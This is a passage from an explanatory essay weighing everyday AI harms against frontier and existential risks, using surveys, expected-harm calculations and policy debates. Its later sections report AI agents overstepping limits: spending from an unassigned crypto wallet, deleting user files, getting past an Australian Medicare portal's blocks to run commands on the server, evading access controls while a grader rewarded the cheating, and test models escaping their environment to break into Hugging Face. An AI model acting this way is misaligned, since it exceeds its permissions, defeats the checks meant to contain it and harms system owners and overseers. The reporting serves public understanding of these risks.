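| Public ratings | Government and insurers' crash tests | Private grades for companies and models | A common test that buyers actually see |

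The first row makes reporting look more complete than it is. Frontier developers, robotaxi operators and device makers report to different offices under different definitions, and nobody adds up the figures.

### Are existing regulators and courts enough?

One respectable view is that AI needs few new institutions. Medical regulators understand diagnosis, banking supervisors understand credit, and both already have inspectors, legal powers and years of case law. Fraud is already illegal, whether or not it is committed with AI. A new AI agency would have to learn all these subjects at once, and its rules might be out of date before they took effect. For frontier models, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes the related argument that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

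Experience so far gives this view some support. The FTC stopped Rite Aid, Italy suspended ChatGPT, and a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay without needing an AI statute. Bommasani and colleagues favour adverse-event reporting, but they say that existing authorities could deal with many of the problems such reporting uncovered. They add that a review of those authorities may reveal gaps where new powers are needed.

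General-purpose products fall into such a gap, because a sector regulator's authority usually depends on what a product is for. When OpenAI launched a health service within ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In American law, a product's intended use largely determines whether it is a medical device, so such a statement can keep a chatbot outside the FDA's rules even if millions of people ask it for a diagnosis. The EU's list of high-risk uses has the same weakness, since it covers the software a school uses to mark exams but not the chatbot a pupil consults at home.

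Courts do little to fill this gap when each person's loss is small. Each victim of the hypothetical assistant loses $200, far less than a lawyer would charge. The Air Canada passenger sued over a modest sum, but had access to a low-cost tribunal and a screenshot of the chatbot's promise. Most people have neither, and many never learn that the answer was wrong. Victims would also struggle to bring a joint claim, because each asked a different question.

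The United States relied on courts and scattered state rules for car safety until 1966. Driving became much safer per mile in that time, but not fast enough to stop total deaths from rising.

Requiring developers to report harm would be the easiest fix, and it could be done without first settling whether a chatbot is a medical device. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who advised on the California report, has urged Congress to pair tests before release with adverse-event reporting so that the government can learn as the technology develops, according to Biometric Update. The requirement could apply above a certain number of users, whatever the model's capability. One federal office could collect the reports and pass a cluster of wrong doses to the FDA or a wave of cloned voices to the FTC. Developers would have to look for injuries themselves as well as forward complaints.

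## Which is larger, the expected harm from mass use or from the frontier?

American frontier laws require developers to prepare for catastrophes but mostly don't cover everyday harms such as wrong doses of medicine. Those priorities make sense if catastrophes account for most of the expected harm from AI. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a very unlikely event can cause more expected harm than frequent small losses if it is large enough.

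Road deaths provide a familiar toll for comparison. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, and about 8 billion people are alive. If $p$ is the yearly chance that AI kills everyone, the two are equal in expectation when

$$p \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}200{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.00015.$$

A yearly chance of human extinction of 0.015 percent, or about 1 in 6,700, therefore carries the same expected number of deaths as a year of road accidents worldwide. If that chance stayed the same for a century, humanity would have a 98.5 percent chance of surviving, while roads would kill 120 million people. Anyone looking back would probably conclude that roads had been the greater danger, even though the expected deaths from the two risks had been equal each year.

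Nobody knows how many people ordinary AI kills, and the number may be far below 1.2 million. The break-even chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The table shows this chance for road deaths and for three possible harms from the mass use of AI.

| Yearly harm | Equivalent deaths | Equally bad yearly chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| World road deaths | 1,200,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
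| 1 percent lower quality of life for 800 million users | 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| $24 billion in extra cybercrime losses | 2,400 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 2 percent more suicides among 800 million users | 1,440 | 1 in 5.6 million |

The cybercrime figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts and skilled forecasters in May and June 2026. The median expert forecast that losses reported to the FBI would reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly and $46 billion if it progresses slowly. The table converts the difference into lives at $10 million each, a little less than the value American government departments use when they assess safety rules.

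The quality-of-life row is pure guesswork, but it shows how a slight harm to each user could add up. If 800 million people each lost 1 percent of their quality of life, the total loss would be 8 million years of healthy life annually, the same as from 200,000 deaths that each came 40 years early. Chatbots could just as plausibly improve the average user's life by 1 percent. No existing study could settle which is true, so the largest entry for AI in the table is also the least certain.

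### How much do the answers depend on the estimate?

Published estimates of frontier risk fall on both sides of the break-even point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks.

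In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

Some people inside the industry give much higher estimates. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People who volunteer estimates publicly are probably more worried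 than their colleagues.

To compare these figures with road deaths, the table puts them in a common unit and spreads each probability evenly over its period. It uses an assumed period of a century for the 2023 survey, which set no deadline, and counts disempowerment as death.

| Estimate | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress (2% by 2100) | 0.027% | 800 million or more | 220,000 or more |
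| Median expert, rapid progress (10% by 2100) | 0.14% | 800 million or more | 1.1 million or more |
| Median AI researcher (5%) | 0.05% | 8 billion | 4.1 million |
| Mean of AI researchers (16.2%) | 0.18% | 8 billion | 14 million |
| Hubinger (10% in ten years) | 1.05% | 8 billion | 84 million |

The highest figure is almost 400 times the lowest. On the slow-progress estimate, frontier AI could be less deadly in expectation than the roads. On the rapid-progress estimate it is about as deadly, and on the others it is deadlier. Expected harm depends on the mean, which a minority of very worried researchers raised to more than three times the median, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports only medians.

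Even the lowest estimate exceeds every AI harm in the first table, though it only slightly exceeds the hypothetical loss of quality of life. Someone who thinks mass use does more expected harm must therefore believe either that frontier risk is well below these medians or that ordinary AI does widespread damage nobody has yet measured.

### Future generations and harms short of death

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between the first war and peace, because survivors of the first war could rebuild, and their descendants might vastly outnumber everyone alive today.

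About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for 1,000 years, extinction now would prevent 130 billion lives. Let $w$ be the weight given to one of those lives relative to a living person's. The break-even chance becomes

$$p = \frac{1.2\text{ million}}{8\text{ billion} + w \times 130\text{ billion}}.$$

If people who would never be born get a weight $w$ of one tenth that of people alive today, the break-even risk falls from 0.015 to 0.0057 percent a year. If they get equal weight, it falls to 0.00087 percent, or about 1 in 115,000. Many philosophers would set $w$ at zero, since people who never exist cannot be deprived of life.

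Assuming a longer future for humanity makes the argument stronger but less useful. If humanity might last for millions of years, almost any probability of extinction above zero outweighs road deaths. The calculation then gives the same answer for a careful estimate and a made-up number, so it can't help a government choose between two remote dangers. If the risk is a few percent per century, the threat to the 8 billion people now alive is enough reason to take frontier risk seriously.

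Counting harms short of death changes the estimate for frontier AI less than the estimate for mass use. Suppose that half the researchers' 5 percent refers to disempowerment without mass death, and that disempowerment is half as bad as dying. Expected harm from the frontier then falls by a quarter, which is tiny compared with the almost 400-fold difference between the estimates of expected deaths. The estimate for mass use depends almost entirely on how much weight harms short of death are given, because most of its harms are mild. Experts seem unsure how to weigh them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on one scale, and overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the experts' main concerns.

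### Why put the frontier first?

Irreversibility is a better reason to prioritise frontier risk than any single estimate of expected harm. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that autonomous systems with undesirable goals could copy themselves across servers, as computer worms do, and gain money and influence, and that humans might then be unable to intervene. They conclude that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

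Road safety offers no way to handle such an event. Lessons from crashes were useful because other drivers survived to benefit from them. Institutions could be set up decades late, after many people had died, and still bring deaths down. Jeffrey Ding observes that new safety arrangements usually follow a severe loss of life, which is discouraging if the first such loss leaves no one to make them.

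There may be warnings, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Some thought that warning events would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and others doubted it. If the first group is right, people could learn something about frontier risk from accidents after all. But they may learn little from an infrastructure failure about a model that deceives its developers.

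### Why distrust the estimates?

Nobody has ever scored a forecaster's accuracy on AI extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no class of similar past events to count and no accepted theory for deriving a rate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) favours setting explicit limits on AI risk, but it also calls the existing estimates highly unreliable and recommends using them to inform decisions, not to determine them.

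The two 2026 surveys are hard to reconcile. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave dangerous AI capabilities alone a 21.5 percent chance of doing catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a 25 percent chance that AI, in any use, would cause an event by 2031 that met a threshold of only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The second event should be much more likely than the first. Counting damage to democracy may explain part of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

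Agreement among AI models doesn't help either. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts.

Researchers can, by contrast, find the victims of present harms. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, calls existential risk a "sleight of hand" because it always concerns something that hasn't happened yet. He thinks it draws regulators and engineers away from actual harms they could reduce. But his list of recent failures weakens the contrast, because most are cases of frontier companies losing control of their models, as people worried about existential risk had predicted.

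Unreliable estimates also don't justify assuming that the risk is low. Anyone who ranks frontier risk below road deaths on expected deaths alone needs good reason to believe that the chance of human extinction is below 0.015 percent a year, or about 1.5 percent over a century. Without a track record, this is as hard to establish as a higher chance.

Koessler and colleagues note that British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. A 0.015 percent chance of extinction, or 1.5 in 10,000, exceeds that limit for every person on Earth. The average person's risk of dying on the road exceeds it too, but most people accept some road risk in return for getting around. People who never use frontier AI would share its risk without having made a similar choice.

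### What would the next unit of effort achieve?

A government with money to spend on AI safety needs to know how much harm the next million dollars would prevent, which may have little to do with which problem is larger. If $H$ is a problem's expected yearly harm and $r$ is the share of it that one more unit of effort removes, the benefit is

$$\text{harm averted} = r \times H.$$

Suppose chatbots cause 1,440 extra suicides a year, and an office collecting reports of such cases would prevent a tenth of them, or 144. Frontier AI causes 4.1 million expected deaths a year on the median researcher's estimate. The same money spent on reducing frontier risk would prevent as many expected deaths if it cut that risk by one part in 28,000. On the slow-progress estimate of 220,000 deaths, it would have to cut the risk by one part in 1,500.

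Although those cuts sound small, no experiment could detect them. For mass use, researchers can compare suicides or wrong doses before and after a change, as NHTSA compared cars with and without air bags. A frontier safety team could remove a thousandth of the risk, remove none of it, or add to it by making a dangerous model easier to sell, and the observed number of extinctions would stay at zero. So $r$ is better known for mass use, although the frontier has the larger $H$ on most estimates.

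Saeri and colleagues offer some evidence about $r$. Their experts thought that "pragmatic" measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from about 21 to 12 percent, and from competition between developers from about 17 to 7 percent. The largest reductions were for risks that had started high, many of them at the frontier. Those risks may be easier to reduce, or they may only have had further to fall, and we can't tell which from the study. The experts also imagined a package of unspecified measures, so we can't use their answers to estimate the effect of an additional dollar of spending.

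Returns normally diminish because the first people to work on a neglected problem can make the easiest improvements. A sensible funder would therefore move money between reducing harm from mass use and reducing harm from the frontier until another dollar did equal good in either. That calculation assumes the money can serve only one of them. Bengio and colleagues reject this assumption, arguing that present and future harms often have similar mechanisms and solutions.

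### How long do abilities stay at the frontier?

Harm from mass use and harm from the frontier overlap more if frontier abilities soon reach everybody. In 2026, some reached the public within weeks. On 26 June, a test model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). By 12 July, developers were reporting that the released GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026).

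Deliberate restraint added only a little more delay. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, but by 12 June it had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to both models that day.

Cheap models follow the frontier closely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. It also found that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Turnover remained rapid in 2026. Half of Kauk's 241 models, which came from one online platform in November, were no more than eight months old. Their prices ranged from roughly 3 cents to $16 per million tokens (word fragments) of input.

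Average test scores may understate how long open models take to match frontier models at particular skills, such as running a long cyberattack, and open models still need hardware. But with a lag of months, controls on a frontier model mostly give people time to prepare for when others have the same ability. The short lag also makes frontier tests useful for anticipating the risks of mass use, since a dangerous skill found in a frontier model may appear in free software within a year. The tests are less informative about ordinary mistakes, because small models make errors that large ones don't.

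### Frontier agents and ordinary harm

Incidents involving OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by using software and websites, provided a series of test cases in 2026. The company began voluntarily disclosing them on 16 September, with six reports published in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A month later the total was 19, according to Forlini. Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and the company had discovered or disclosed them only months later.

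The breach of an Australian government website began when OpenAI's researchers gave an internal model a routine request to look into public spending on medicine, as Anthony Albanese explained in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the country's health statistics institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. After the portal repeatedly blocked it, the model found a way to run its own commands on the server, read some internal files and wrote a small test file. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

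Nobody seems to have been hurt. The portal held spending statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The response was still alarming. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The team wrote to a mailbox for tips from the public, and staff opened the message a day and a half later.

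In one similar case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical. An automated grader then marked some of its answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, warns that when a grader misses cheating and rewards it, cheating becomes more likely next time.

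The damage in these cases was ordinary aggregate harm, such as leaked statistics, misspent money and lost files, but the behaviour belongs with frontier risk because a model that gets round a block on a statistics portal might do the same at a power company. A government that treated the two kinds of harm as separate categories would have trouble classifying any of these cases. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

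Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, argues that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger one in a tightly closed environment. His main example is a group of OpenAI models that escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters for the test, and the network was less isolated than assumed. Lorica recommends narrow permissions, spending limits and human approval for irreversible actions. These measures would both protect a small firm's database and make a frontier model easier to contain, at least until a model became good enough at hacking to give itself new permissions.

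### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

The division also fails if enough ordinary harm can end in catastrophe. In a paper first circulated in 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, in which a very capable system causes a sudden disaster, from accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption gradually weaken a society and make one another worse. A shock that a stronger society would have survived, such as a wave of attacks on power grids, then causes an irreversible collapse.

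A toy model shows why adding up the small harms would miss this. Suppose the chance of a shock larger than $x$ in any year is $e^{-x}$, and a society collapses if a shock exceeds its resilience. With a resilience of 10, the yearly chance of collapse is 0.0045 percent. If small harms reduce resilience by a fifth, to 8, the chance rises to 0.034 percent, more than seven times as high. In this example, harms that each look minor raise the risk from well below the break-even point to more than twice the break-even point.

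Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave all 24 risks, including familiar ones such as fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy, at least a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with pragmatic measures in place. However, the survey's definition of catastrophe included harm far less severe than human extinction.

The history of road deaths gives a reason to doubt Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative existential risk. Societies often respond to a growing toll by building institutions that reduce it, as they did with cars, and more than a million road deaths a year have not brought any country close to collapse. Accumulated harm would be existential only if it outpaced such repairs or damaged the means of making them, such as courts, a free press and public trust. That is possible, but nobody has measured a society's resilience or shown where the threshold lies, and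 without a threshold almost any social problem could be labelled existential.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, competition would push every firm and government to use it, even those that would prefer not to. People would then lose the power they get from being able to strike, boycott or withhold taxes. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and each step could look sensible to whoever takes it.

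Critics reply that a slow process leaves time to respond. Voters could tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for people, and anyone with a reliable AI adviser could ask it whether they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence over the economy can bring influence over politics and culture, so people may lose the ability to correct course while they are still debating the problem. Another objection is that the power most people lost might go to a few owners or officials rather than to machines, which would be a political disaster but not the disempowerment of humanity. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's group gave roughly a 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

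Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit the accident curve, because it results from AI that works well. If AI recommended fewer wrong doses and invented fewer citations, firms and ministries would have more reason to replace people with it. A regulator could cut the harm rate every year, as road regulators did, and still speed up disempowerment.

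## Has attention to the frontier drawn effort away from deployed systems?

Critics have argued for years that worry about an AI catastrophe takes attention from people AI is already harming. In 2023 Nature's editors urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) set out the fuller argument that money, talent and attention are finite, so a focus on unlikely disasters postpones justice for people AI harms today, many of them in marginalised communities.

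The argument combines three claims: that frontier risk receives more effort than everyday harm, that deployed systems receive too little effort, and that the effort spent on the frontier is the reason they do. Each claim could be true without the others.

### Who studies deployed AI?

The most direct audit is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also searched all titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses, such as "clinician", "misinformation" or "sycophancy" (a chatbot's habit of flattering its users). They split credit for each paper according to where its authors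 worked, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
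| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

These areas account for 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies'. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies rely on to block harmful replies. The companies concentrated on tests before release and on alignment (training a model to behave as intended), and largely left research on bias to the universities.

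The percentages make the neglect look worse than it is, because most generative AI papers have nothing to do with safety. By the audit's breakdown, roughly a sixth of the safety papers fall in the risky areas. The search terms are also narrow. The medical terms listed are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search might miss a study of parents asking a chatbot about fever medicine. Research done before release also covers more than catastrophe. It includes training models to give more accurate answers, which helps those parents.

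Counting papers also misses much of what companies do. Staff who tune filters, block accounts or answer complaints rarely publish, and their employers have legal reasons to keep what they find private. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps for competitive reasons. The audit ends in March 2025, before the publication of OpenAI's estimates of how many users were in distress and the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues. It is a poor measure of what the companies spent, though it is a good guide to what outsiders could learn from them.

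Roytburg and Miller found almost as many papers on AI safety as on AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 that concerned either field. Of these, 2,874 used only the vocabulary of safety, 2,959 used only that of ethics, and 609 used both. The choice of conferences favours ethics, because two specialist ethics conferences supplied nearly 1,500 of the papers searched, while the one specialist safety conference supplied about 130. Safety papers could outnumber ethics papers by nearly two to one at the general conferences.

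Not all of that safety research concerns the frontier, however. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, found a great deal of safety work on practical problems with current systems, such as errors caused by deliberately misleading inputs. The two fields together also produced only about 6 percent of the papers at these conferences, so if either needs more researchers, the rest of AI research is a more obvious source than the other field.

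Money is harder to compare, because funders define their categories differently and banks record checks on their credit models as compliance spending. Funders have committed large sums to both kinds of work. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, offered about $40 million in one call for technical safety research. That October, ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on jobs, education, democracy and culture. Neither figure is a total for its field.

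Government institutes also combine work on frontier risks with work on everyday harms. Britain's began in 2023 as a frontier AI taskforce with £100 million. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias, but they also gave it a team on criminal misuse, which covers other everyday harms, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

### Why do developers report so little?

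Developers say less about several everyday harms than they used to. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Grades ran from 0 for no mention to 3 for a detailed evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The gap partly reflects how the sources were selected, since an outside study was included only if it had evaluated something, whereas a developer could score zero by leaving a topic out.

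The average grade for reporting environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. For bias, it fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 the next quarter. Some quarters include only a handful of models, and companies may have run tests without publishing the results. But companies that once published such results could presumably still do so.

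The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and that the political climate had led the company to play down bias. Another said the environment had become a sensitive subject. Developers paid most attention to offensive content, which can embarrass a company. Companies would have the same motives if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

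The companies best known for frontier safety research report more about bias than the average developer, whereas they should report least if concern about the frontier had crowded out that work. Reuel and colleagues compare 16 developers in detail, and the average grade for bias is about 0.84. Anthropic scores 1.22, OpenAI 1.47 and Google 2.0. Large companies may simply do more of everything, and the reports from Google and Anthropic have become less detailed over time, but the comparison does not support the idea that frontier safety work displaces work on bias.

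Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology. They argue that alignment research grew out of philosophical work on existential risk, and that it taught researchers to see the model itself, rather than the product built around it, as the source of danger. This is plausible as history, but they do not measure how much of the gap it explains. Universities sell no chatbots and do most of the research on bias, yet their share of papers on risky uses was only 2 percentage points higher than companies' share. The audit's explanation is that the same philosophy reached universities too. A simpler explanation, which the audit also documents, is that companies hold the records of how people use AI, while academics depend on news reports and a few released collections of chats.

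The best evidence that deployed systems get too little study is that nobody has answered basic questions about them, such as whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides. Answering these questions would cost little given how many people are affected.

### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harm?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the causal claim on 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much each would matter.

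The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

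One result does fit the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The third study, which had more participants, found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few chance findings were to be expected.

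The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care less about bias or misinformation. They are much weaker evidence about effects on funding or law. A survey respondent can worry more about every risk at once, but a grant committee can't give the same million dollars to two projects. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of lobbying, and the participants were not the people who write budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, setting the experiments beside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can hide documented social, economic and environmental harms.

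State frontier laws mostly leave out everyday harms, but California's legislature passed its frontier law and its companion chatbot law in the same session. Attention to catastrophe did not stop lawmakers there from acting on chatbots and suicide, and it may have helped by making AI a political subject. This is only weak evidence, since it comes from one state. A proper test would take funders or regulators whose frontier budgets suddenly grew and compare their other work with that of similar bodies whose frontier budgets did not. Without such a comparison, the claim that frontier work causes the neglect of deployed systems remains unproved.

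It also isn't clear that the two kinds of work compete for people. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, accepts about 4 to 7 percent of applicants. If many of those it rejects are capable, the shortage is of paid posts rather than people, and a frontier company can hire a researcher without depriving a hospital of one.

### Does safety belong to the model or to the system around it?

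In *Unsafe at any AUC*, the critics Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) base their case on safety science rather than on counts of papers. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) Safety science is the study of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle. Their central point is that accidents often happen when every component works as specified, because the danger lies in how components, people and organisations interact.

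One of their examples is a model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs and treated high costs as a sign of serious illness. Less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. Even if it had predicted costs perfectly, it could still have given the wrong patients low priority. The developers had worried about bias, but they missed the effect of choosing to predict costs.

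Human oversight can fail in a similar way. If a hospital tells a nurse to check a chatbot's advice, the nurse gets the blame for any dangerous recommendation that slips through, even if the nurse lacked the time or information to catch it. Kroll and colleagues see a parallel between the carmakers Nader criticised, who left the car out of their definition of safety, and AI developers, who they say define safety as a model's score on a test. They think nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where people will use it, what it can control and who has the authority to stop it. They therefore reject the idea of risk "from AI" as such, especially when it draws attention away from real systems.

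The point about interactions is strong, and it holds at the frontier too. OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face partly because of how OpenAI had set up the test. But the point does not justify ignoring systems that do not exist yet. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Thinking about loss of control before it happens is much the same exercise on a larger scale. They also assert that existential framings distract people, but they do not measure this effect.

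Researchers who concentrate on catastrophe reply that theirs is the neglected subject. Customers, journalists and courts give companies some reason to fix a chatbot that recommends wrong doses. Companies have less reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue them and they would get only a tiny share of the benefit of preventing it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a similar point by quoting a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny, which says human survival may be "a good requiring deliberate policies to protect". ARCHES also says that AI could endanger humanity without matching human intelligence, and that uncertainty about when such systems will arrive is a reason to start some of the research immediately.

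Frontier safety can also lose resources to products. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. The argument that frontier safety deserves more effort because it is neglected is most convincing for research like this, which has no early commercial payoff. It is weaker for alignment and testing in general, which also make chatbots easier to sell.

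### One field or two?

Part of the dispute is about what "AI safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the term should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They object to a narrower usage, common in the field, that reserves it for catastrophic risks from future systems. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both were in its training text. Drawing a boundary between the two harms would therefore divide researchers who study the same mechanism.

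They recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that conferences publish both kinds of work together, and that funders of safety research accept applicants who make no claim about catastrophe. They acknowledge that work on catastrophe would then no longer get priority automatically, but argue that it would still get priority if it prevented more harm than the alternatives.

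That reply depends on a committee being able to tell which project prevents more harm, but nobody can measure a cut in frontier risk as they can a fall in wrong doses. A committee that rewards measurable results might therefore underfund frontier research even if it would prevent more harm. Reserving a share of the budget for each kind of work would avoid this, though it would keep some of the boundary between them.

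The two communities now have little to do with each other. In the network that Roytburg and Miller mapped, 83 percent of collaborations stayed inside one community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to grade 3,555 papers from both fields and classed 95.4 percent as not engaging with the other side. Only 59 papers tried to bridge the fields, and 32 mainly attacked the opposing one. Many of the rest had no reason to mention the other field, since a paper on filtering insults need not discuss extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want both fields to work on problems they already share, such as making models' workings visible and research results reproducible. They don't recommend a full merger, because it might suppress useful disagreement.

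### Safety staff where people use AI

Some practitioners, particularly in computer security, think the argument about research priorities overlooks the organizations that use AI, where most of the work has to happen. A company that rents space on a cloud provider's servers still has to secure whatever it puts there. American bank regulators issued similar guidance on statistical models in 2011, telling banks to have independent staff check the models they use, including those they buy. By the same logic, a hospital that adopts an AI model needs somebody who understands how it fails and can switch it off. The developer can't see the hospital's patients, the permissions its software has, or the shortcuts its staff take when they are busy.

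Many organisations have begun to assign this work, though often to people without technical training. In a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals in 45 countries by IAPP, a privacy association, and the software firm Credo AI, about 77 percent of organisations were working on AI governance. Roughly half of the people responsible worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments, and many of them would struggle to test a medical chatbot, though they can write a policy on its use.

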